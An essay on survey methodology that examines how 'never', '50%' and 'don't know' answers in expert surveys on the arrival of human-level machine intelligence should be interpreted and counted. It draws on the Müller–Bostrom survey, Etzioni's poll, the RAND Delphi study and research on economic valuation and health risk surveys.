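Nobody can look up the true value of an unspoilt coast to check people's answers, so Arrow and colleagues argued that the answers should at least be consistent with each other. In one study they discuss, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. If the amounts measured how much people valued the birds, people should have offered at least somewhat more to save 100 times as many.

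Defenders of the method replied that the question was unclear. Respondents had read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were about 2%, so the two losses may have seemed equally small. The panel still thought the result raised serious questions.

This test doesn't require respondents to explain their answers, so it is useful for old AI surveys. The "never" counts in Müller and Bostrom's survey pass a version of the test because they rise with the required probability.

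### "50%" as a way of saying "no idea"

Health researchers found hidden "don't know" answers in the middle of the scale. Several surveys asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and surprisingly many answered exactly 50%. When an event is unlikely, fewer people should tend to choose each higher percentage. For example, if 30 people say 20%, 20 say 30% and 10 say 40%, it would be odd for 60 to say 50%.

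In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) report two studies in which this "blip" appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and vanished when they could choose from a scale with explicit options. It's hard to see why a list of options would change what people believe about the risk of cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people who wrote "50" meant "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea.

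A follow-up question can also detect hidden "don't know" answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, then asked whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. They expected people who answered 50% to be more likely than others not to know, especially if they had little education or skill with numbers. Their follow-up question is more direct than asking respondents how confident they are, because someone can be "somewhat confident" in a number they just made up.

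Researchers can try to correct the results of a finished survey. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, consider how to redistribute the excess 50s among the other answers. Any such correction has to assume what the people who gave those 50s would otherwise have said, and if they had no idea, there may be no correct assumption.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey could contain some of these 50s. Its median answer for the chance of HLMI (which the survey defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) within 40 years was exactly 50%. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether far more people chose 50% than 40% or 60%. The median alone isn't suspicious, since 50% is a sensible answer and people like round numbers. AI experts are much better with numbers than the general public, so they may be less likely to answer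 50% when they mean "don't know".

If the effect exists, the question format determines which way it distorts the results. An expert who has no idea and enters 50% for the next 40 years seems to think HLMI could easily come within a few decades. The same expert might tick "never" on a form with a list of dates, and would then seem to think HLMI will never come.

Researchers could also test answers of exactly 0% by adding options such as 0.1% and 0.01%. If fewer people then chose zero, some had probably been rounding down. Those who still chose zero would be more likely to mean it, though a few might be protesting.

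### "Up to God"

When demographers ask women how many children they would like, some give an answer that isn't a number, such as "it's up to God" or "I don't know". Interviewers usually press for a number before recording any other answer, but some women still don't give one. Like the people who typed "never" into AI Impacts' number field, these women have declined to answer in the requested form.

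Demographers have often treated non-numeric answers such as "up to God" as informative, taking them to mean that a woman doesn't think of family size as something she can choose. In 2017, the sociologists Margaret Frye and Lauren Bachan tested this idea with 19 years of data from 32 countries. They found that non-numeric answers fell most sharply early in a country's move to smaller families. Women with more education and more knowledge of contraception were less likely to give such answers.

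Frye and Bachan's findings about education fit two explanations. Women may begin to give numbers when they begin to see family size as a choice. But schooling also makes people more used to numbers and questionnaires, so a woman might learn to say "four" without feeling any more in control of how many children she has.

A fall in the number of "never" or "I can't say" answers about AI would be similarly ambiguous. Experts might have become more convinced that HLMI will arrive, or they might just be used to reading and repeating dates for it. Gates found in 2022 that most interviewees hadn't thought about the world 50 years ahead, and it must be harder for an AI researcher to avoid the subject now. To tell which explanation is right, surveyors would have to ask the same experts repeatedly and record their reasons as well as their dates.

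### Does offering "no opinion" help?

Many pollsters deliberately leave "don't know" off their questionnaires. They are following a 2002 study by the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues, which used interviews from around 1990. It found that people who pick "don't know" often have an opinion but are avoiding the effort of working it out. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough to get past the question. On this view, offering the option loses real answers without improving the remaining ones.

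Arrow and colleagues, by contrast, had recommended that valuation surveys offer a "no-answer" option, because "many people will answer survey questions without apparent difficulty" even when they don't understand the questions well. Interviewers would then ask anyone who chose it to explain why, without suggesting a reason.

The 1993 experiment tested this recommendation, and Krosnick was one of the researchers. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, describe interviews with 622 people about a plan to protect an Alaskan sound from another large oil spill. Ships would escort tankers through it, and each household would pay a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The researchers assigned people at random to one of two versions of the question, and only one version offered the option "would not vote". Adding up the votes for all four tax amounts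 gives:

| | Option not offered (300 people) | Option offered (322 people) |
|---|---|---|
| For the plan | 53% | 52% |
| Against the plan | 41% | 30% |
| Would not vote, or not sure | 7% | 18% |

The extra 11 percentage points of non-voters came almost entirely from the "against" votes, so Carson and colleagues concluded that people who chose "would not vote" would otherwise have voted against the plan. About a quarter of the "against" votes in the first version therefore seem to have come from people who would rather not have voted. But each group had only about 300 people, so a shift of several points in the "for" votes could have gone unnoticed.

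The same fraction probably doesn't apply to Etzioni's poll, where it would remove 5 of the 20 "nevers". Voting against a tax leaves things as they are, so it is a natural choice for someone who is unsure, while "never" is a much bolder claim. An undecided AAAI fellow would probably have been most comfortable choosing "more than 25 years", so hidden "don't know" answers may have inflated that option instead.

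Some evidence suggests that experts also give ordinary answers when they don't know. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* describes a survey of specialists in environment and health whose first questionnaire had no "I don't know" option. The organisers had debated including one. The arguments against it were that more questions would probably get answered without it, and that if carefully chosen experts couldn't answer them, nobody could. One participant later commented on a confusing question about a chemical in sediment: "I ticked off low when didn't know". In the results, that answer would have looked the same as a real estimate that the chance was low.

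A more recent experiment suggests that letting people skip questions isn't enough. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online about eight political issues. Everyone could skip questions, but only half saw a "don't know" option. The group without it skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. The other group chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, about 15% of the total. One respondent answered "don't know" about an inheritance tax, later got the same question without that option, and wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

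So a low number of blanks doesn't show that nearly everyone has an opinion. AI Impacts' respondents left 4% of questions blank, far more than Elkjær and Wlezien's did, perhaps because experts feel freer to skip questions. Even so, a larger group could have had no estimate and entered one anyway.

Elkjær and Wlezien also tested Krosnick's view that the option only encourages laziness. Offering it shifted the balance of opinion among people who took a side by about 1 percentage point on average, too little to rule out chance. This fits Krosnick's view, because the people who chose the option would otherwise have split much like everyone else. But among people who knew little about politics, the option sometimes changed the results a lot. Without it, they divided almost evenly over whether to keep the inheritance tax, as they would if many were guessing. When the option was offered, only 39%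 of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax.

People who saw the "don't know" option but still gave an opinion were also more confident in it, especially on the inheritance tax. This suggests that the option removes some empty answers, mostly on unfamiliar subjects and from people who know less about them. AI researchers know a lot about AI, but many may know little about forecasting it, so the option would probably remove both empty answers and real opinions. Surveyors could recover some of the real opinions by asking everyone who chooses "don't know" for a best guess afterwards.

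### Where the comparison breaks down

A $0 payment and a "never" are both valid answers at the end of a scale, but people who dislike the question can also give either one in protest. Economists deal with this mainly by asking for reasons, which AI surveys seldom do. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers, for example, asked people to explain if they called a question ill-posed, but not if they disagreed with the statement. Arrow and colleagues wanted every yes and every no to be followed by an open question about the reason. In an AI survey, that would mean also asking people who give dates. They may object to the question too, since Richard Sutton and others who criticized Müller and Bostrom's questions seem to expect HLMI.

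However, economists generally assume that a protester has some true value in mind, which a better question could bring out. People who answer "never" because they reject the concept have no date in mind, so replacing their answers with an average of everyone else's would attribute to them an opinion they don't hold.

An expert's objection may also be evidence about the milestone. "The oil companies should pay" is a view about fairness and doesn't help estimate how much a clean coast is worth. But when Pat Hayes told Kruel that intelligence has no levels, he made a claim about intelligence. If he is right, the people who named a year were answering a badly defined question. A researcher who removed his reply as a protest would lose an expert's judgement on the subject of the survey. The respondent who called Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire boring, however, gave no information about AI.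 Because objections differ in this way, analysts have to read each one before deciding what to do with it.

Statements about payments are also easier to check against what people do. Arrow and colleagues describe a study of two Montana rivers that needed enough water flowing for rare fish. Researchers asked one group whether they would donate to maintain the flow, and gave a similar group the chance to donate for real. More people were willing when the donation was imaginary, although those who gave real money gave about as much as the others had said they would. A "never" about HLMI has no such test. If HLMI arrives, every "never" that was a forecast of impossibility will be wrong, but a protester's "never" was not a forecast, and researchers could tell the two apart only from reasons recorded at the time.

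## Whether "never" should count as probability that the event never happens

The average probability that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave to HLMI never arriving could be anywhere from zero to about 18%, depending on how one treats the 28 replies that had a "never" in the 90% row.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to drop the "never" answers, as if those people had skipped the question. Müller and Bostrom did this separately for each probability level. If nobody left a blank, their averages used 168 dates for a 10% probability, 163 for 50% and 142 for 90%. Dropping the answers saves the analyst from having to interpret them, but the averages then describe the whole group only if the people who ticked "never" would otherwise have given much the same dates as everyone else. People who doubt that HLMI will arrive would probably have given different dates.

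An analyst can instead count every "never" as certainty that the event won't happen. Readers do this when they take "16.5% answered never" to mean "16.5% think it's impossible." They assume that everyone who answered "never" was giving a sincere forecast and had no doubt about it.

A more careful analyst can use the limit that each row implies. For example, a "never" in the 90% row implies that the respondent sees less than a 90% chance of the event ever happening. This gives a range for each person instead of a single number, and it assumes that respondents read the rows literally and answered consistently.

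The most demanding policy is to ask people what they meant and treat each meaning differently:

| Meaning of "never" | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Considered "never" | enters the person's own probability of never |
| Emphatic "never" | enters a late date |
| Refusal to guess | records a "don't know" |
| Protest answer | treats the answer as missing and publishes the number of protests |
| Concept rejection | reports it separately, as an objection to the question |
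| Wish | asks again for a forecast |

This assumes that people can explain their answers and that their explanations are stable. They may not be, since 9 of the 30 researchers who told Gates that AGI won't happen also gave a date for it. Still, Müller and Bostrom might have been able to write back to some of the people who ticked "never" and ask them to explain. Outside the Greek group, each invitation contained its own link, so they knew who had responded.

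### Working through the 170 replies

If nobody left a row blank and everyone answered consistently, the replies fall into the four groups worked out earlier, each with its own limits:

| "Never" ticked for | Replies | Lowest probability of never | Highest probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% | 50% |
| no row | 142 | 0% | 10% |

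Averaging over all 170 replies gives:

lowest average = (2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 21 × 0.1) ÷ 170 = 6.4 ÷ 170 = 3.8%

highest average = (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 21 × 0.5 + 142 × 0.1) ÷ 170 = 31.2 ÷ 170 = 18.4%

So if people answered literally, the group's average probability that the event never happens was between 3.8% and 18.4%. Counting the 28 "never" answers as 100% and everyone else's as 0% gives 28 ÷ 170, or 16.5%. Dropping the 28 leaves 142 people, whose average could be anything from 0 to 10%.

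The 16.5% falls inside the range only because two errors partly cancel out. The row limits put the 28 doubters' average doubt between 23% and 61%, so entering 100% for each is far too high. The other 142 may each have had up to 10% doubt, so entering zero for all of them is probably too low.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 142 people who did not tick "never" in any row. Their possible small doubts account for 8.4 of the range's 14.6 percentage points, while the two people who ticked "never" in every row account for only 0.1. A surveyor would therefore improve the estimate more by asking everybody for their probability that the event never happens than by questioning those two.

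When a survey lists dates without stating probabilities, the answers tell us much less about the average probability of "never". Suppose each of Etzioni's 80 fellows chose the period in which their probability of superintelligence passed 50%. Then the 20 who answered "never" put the chance that it never arrives above 50%, and the other 60 put it at 50% or less. The group's average could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

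### What happens to the dates

An analyst who only wants a median date can sort the "never" answers after all the dates, without turning them into numbers. This works because the median is the middle answer and doesn't depend on how late the last answers are.

In the 90% row, the middle of the 170 answers is about the 85th, which is roughly the 60th percentile of the 142 dated answers (85 ÷ 142 ≈ 0.6). The published median, 2075, is the 50th percentile of the dated answers, so the median for the whole group is probably later, though the published tables don't show by how much. The 50% row has only 7 "nevers", so the middle answer moves from the 50th percentile of the dated answers to about the 52nd, and the published median of 2040 would barely change.

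This weakens one of the survey's main conclusions. Müller and Bostrom write that experts think AI will reach overall human ability "very likely (with 90% probability) by 2075". About half of the 142 dated answers (71) gave that year or an earlier one, but those make up only 42% of all 170 replies. Most replies gave a later year or "never". The conclusion about a 50% probability by 2040 holds up better, since about 48% of all replies gave that year or an earlier one.

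Curve fitting can also remove a "never" unintentionally. Adamczewski found that when one of Grace and colleagues' gamma curves can't match all three of a person's answers, it tends to match two closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

Curve fitting could easily erase the "never" of someone like Maria, who would type it only for the 90% probability. A curve that fits her other two answers and then rises to 100% is off by just 10 percentage points at the third, which counts as a small error in the fitting. The data would then show her as sure that AGI will come. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points and found that the group's combined forecast hardly changed, so losing these answers matters mainly to anyone who wants to study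 the doubters.

### The case for counting "never"

The experts who ticked "never" chose one of the answers on the form, so it would be odd to calculate the results as if they hadn't replied.

Dropping their answers can also make the average date earlier when an expert becomes more doubtful. Suppose three experts give 2040, 2100 and 3000 as the years by which they see a 90% chance of HLMI. Their average is 2380. The third expert then becomes more doubtful and changes 3000 to "never". If the analyst drops that answer, the average falls to 2070, and the group appears to expect HLMI 310 years sooner. The two remaining answers are also much closer together than the original three were.

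Not every "never" should count as certainty that the event won't happen. An analyst who enters a 100% probability of never for a tick in the 90% row is recording something the person didn't choose. The form also had no "don't know" box, so a few people may have ticked "never" as the closest option. These are reasons not to enter 100%, but they don't justify excluding the people who ticked "never".

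Müller and Bostrom reported the number of "never" answers beneath their tables of averages, so readers can add those respondents back in, as in the calculation above.

### Answers that aren't beliefs

The main argument against counting "never" as a prediction that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will never happen is that some experts may answer that way in protest or because they refuse to guess. Such answers aren't beliefs about HLMI, so counting them can move the group's average away from what its members think.

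This is true, but dropping the answer also involves an assumption. As when economists drop protest zeros, the analyst in effect assumes that the protester shares everyone else's opinion.

The objection matters more for Etzioni's poll than for the Müller–Bostrom survey. On the Müller–Bostrom form, at most two people ticked "never" in every row, as a protester probably would. Removing both changes the range for the average probability of never from 3.8–18.4% to 2.7–17.4%, so the conclusion is about the same whatever they meant. Etzioni's poll had no rows to compare, and all 20 "nevers" could in principle be protests. Counting each "never" as certainty that the event will never happen adds 1.25 percentage points to the average for each one that was a protest.

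A refusal to guess is harder to spot than a protest, because someone with no estimate might tick "never" only in the 90% row, where it feels like the safest answer. The row limits are still fairly harmless in that case, because using them means reading "never" as unwillingness to commit to 90%, which is accurate. But it also means treating the person's year in the 50% row as a real opinion, when it may have been a guess.

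### Zero and Cromwell's rule

Counting a "never" as certainty means giving HLMI a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could then change. Cromwell's rule says that people should reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone shows to be false or true. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

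The reason lies in Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability. It is easiest to follow in odds, where 1 to 4 means a probability of 20%:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if HLMI is coming ÷ how likely it is if HLMI isn't)

Ingrid, the imaginary respondent who gives HLMI one chance in a thousand, has odds of 1 to 999. Suppose a machine completes a year's trial as an accountant, a nurse and a bricklayer, and does each job as well as the people beside it. If she thinks this result is 100 times as likely if HLMI is coming as it would be otherwise, her new odds are 100 to 999, or about 9%. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring them to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%.

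Someone who starts at zero gets 0 × 100 = 0 after the first trial and 0 again after the second. No further evidence would change this, even if machines took over one profession after another. Hardly anybody would behave like this, so a literal zero poorly describes what nearly everyone who ticks "never" believes.

However, Cromwell's rule only affects which number an analyst enters for a considered "never", and is not a reason to discard the answer. The analyst can enter a 1% or a 0.1% chance of HLMI, and the choice makes little difference to a simple average. If all 28 doubters count as 99% sure of "never" instead of 100%, the group's average probability of "never" falls from 16.5% to 16.3%.

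The choice matters much more for methods that give weight to extreme answers. Adamczewski tried limiting the most extreme probabilities in the 2023 data, for example by raising those below 1% to 1%, or those below 0.1% to 0.1%. He did not use this for his main result because the cut-off is highly subjective and greatly affects the outcome.

A few respondents might insist on a probability of zero because they think HLMI is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The rule allows zero for real contradictions. But a person can be wrong about whether something is a contradiction, so a philosopher with an apparent proof that machines can't think should allow for a mistake in the proof.

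### When there may be no event

Concept rejection is a harder case, because a probability has to be about a definite claim. The probabilities that HLMI will exist at some time and that it will never exist must add up to 100%, so an analyst who enters 0% for the first also enters 100% for the second. But a respondent who thinks that "most human professions" has no definite meaning accepts neither claim. Similarly, if a form asked for the chance that computers will ever become wise, many people would want to know what counts as wise before they gave any number, including zero.

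Leaving such people out of the average is more accurate than inventing a probability for them. But a report that gives only the average then omits their objection, which affects every date in the report if it's right.

The surveyor can reply by defining the event precisely, for example with a fixed list of professions and named judges. Even if some respondents found that event uninteresting, they could then give it a probability.

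The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried something similar in 1963. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe how 82 people, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, forecast developments in science, automation, space and other areas. The study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without meeting. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for them.

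One item was about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", which means at least a quarter of the panel thought the event would probably never happen. Gordon and Helmer changed the item to a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", and the upper quartile became 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams. The upper quartile moved earlier again, to 2000.

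This fits the idea that some of the early "nevers" were objections to a vague phrase, but it's weak evidence. The reworded milestone, a high score on an IQ test, is also much easier to reach. A panel typically returned 14 or 15 questionnaires per round, so a few people changing their minds or dropping out could have moved the upper quartile. Answers to repeated questions tended to converge anyway, and by the end the middle half usually spanned only about five-eighths as many years as at the start. Gordon and Helmer present the item as an example of the effect they had hoped rewording would have, but they say they can't point to a general pattern of success.

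The new wording has a clear advantage, because anyone can now check it by giving a machine an IQ test. The first version didn't say what would count as a machine becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, so a "never" in answer to it can't turn out right or wrong. This is a good reason not to treat that "never" as a probability.

### How past "never" answers fared

The RAND study is old enough that we can see how some of its "never" answers turned out. Most of its forecasts gave the year by which an event had an even chance of happening, so "never" meant about the same as in the 50% row of the Müller–Bostrom form. Gordon and Helmer counted "never" as later than any year when they calculated medians and quartiles. They also asked people who disagreed with the majority why they did.

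One of the reasons they recorded has since proved wrong. The science panel was asked when hereditary defects would be corrected by altering genes, and its final median was the year 2000. A minority thought this "will take longer or occur never". The minority argued that doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was developing, when the foetus is inaccessible, so someone would first have to find a way to grow babies outside the womb.

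In 2000 doctors in Paris reported using gene therapy to treat infants born with a severe immune disorder. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for the inherited blood disorder sickle-cell disease. Doctors take blood stem cells from the patient, edit a gene in them and put them back. The minority had reasoned sensibly, but their assumption that gene therapy would require access to a foetus turned out to be false.

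They may not all have been equally wrong. Someone who only expected the work to continue past 2000 could point out that approved treatments arrived well after that. Gordon and Helmer put "longer" and "never" together in one summary, so nobody can tell how many people had ruled the event out.

Other "nevers" from the study have lasted well. These five items all had an upper quartile of "never":

| Milestone | Lower quartile | Median | Situation in 2026 |
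|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial travel around the world by ballistic rocket | 1985 | 2000 | not in service |
| Linking a brain to a computer to extend a person's intelligence (science panel) | 1990 | 2020 | implants exist, but mainly to restore lost abilities |
| Crewed bombers that can manoeuvre in Earth orbit | 1990 | 2500 | none |
| Teaching by recording information directly on the brain | 1997 | 2600 | not achieved |
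| A military force on the Moon | 1999 | never | none |

After 62 years, none of these "nevers" has clearly turned out wrong, and the forecasts with the earliest dates look much worse. A quarter of the answers gave at least even odds of a military force on the Moon by 1999. The brain implant milestone has become hard to judge, because a person who can't move or speak can now use an implant to write on a computer, but it's arguable whether this extends the person's intelligence.

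The five items are not a representative sample of "never" answers. They come from a list of developments that Gordon and Helmer thought might matter for future weapons, and several are things that governments may not want to pay for. The study's weapons panel also dropped 26 of its 58 suggestions because most members thought them infeasible or ineffective, so the published forecasts leave out some of its most sceptical judgements.

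"Never" also has an advantage in any comparison of this kind. Events can prove it wrong but not right, so it stays open as long as nothing happens, while a dated forecast fails if its deadline passes without the event. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, 6 of the 123 voters expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 10 years, and by 2016 they were wrong. The 50 who voted "never" haven't been tested yet. A list of failed forecasts from that vote would therefore include only optimists, regardless of which side turns out to be right.

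The choice of policy also affects the scoring. If HLMI arrives in 2035, an analyst who counted every "never" as certainty that it wouldn't will report that 28 of Müller and Bostrom's replies were completely wrong, even though 21 of them gave HLMI at least an even chance of arriving some day. Its arrival would count heavily against the two replies with "never" in every row, less heavily against the five with "never" in only the 50% and 90% rows, and hardly at all against the other 21.

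The gene therapy case suggests that a considered "never" is most useful when the expert gives a reason. Once doctors could treat a patient's own cells after birth, anyone who knew the minority's reason could see that it no longer applied, more than 20 years before regulators approved Casgevy. They could not have seen this from an unexplained "never". Similarly, if an AI researcher says "never" because, for example, a machine would need a body, people can check long before anyone builds HLMI whether machines without bodies are learning the relevant skills.

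The record can't provide similar evidence about protest answers. If one of the science panelists had answered "never" because the questionnaire annoyed him, he would have made no forecast, but the arrival of gene therapy would still have made him look like a failed sceptic. If he had given the same answer about a military force on the Moon for the same reason, he would look like a good forecaster. Protest answers therefore add both undeserved failures and undeserved successes to the record, and knowing whether the event happened doesn't help to identify them.

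Respondents' wishes can also distort their answers. One of the RAND panelists objected that some of the forecasts might influence the events they predicted. Gordon and Helmer conceded that a respondent could be tempted to "play politics" and might have to choose between the answer he thought right and the one he thought true. They also admitted they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, even if that had meant another round of questionnaires.
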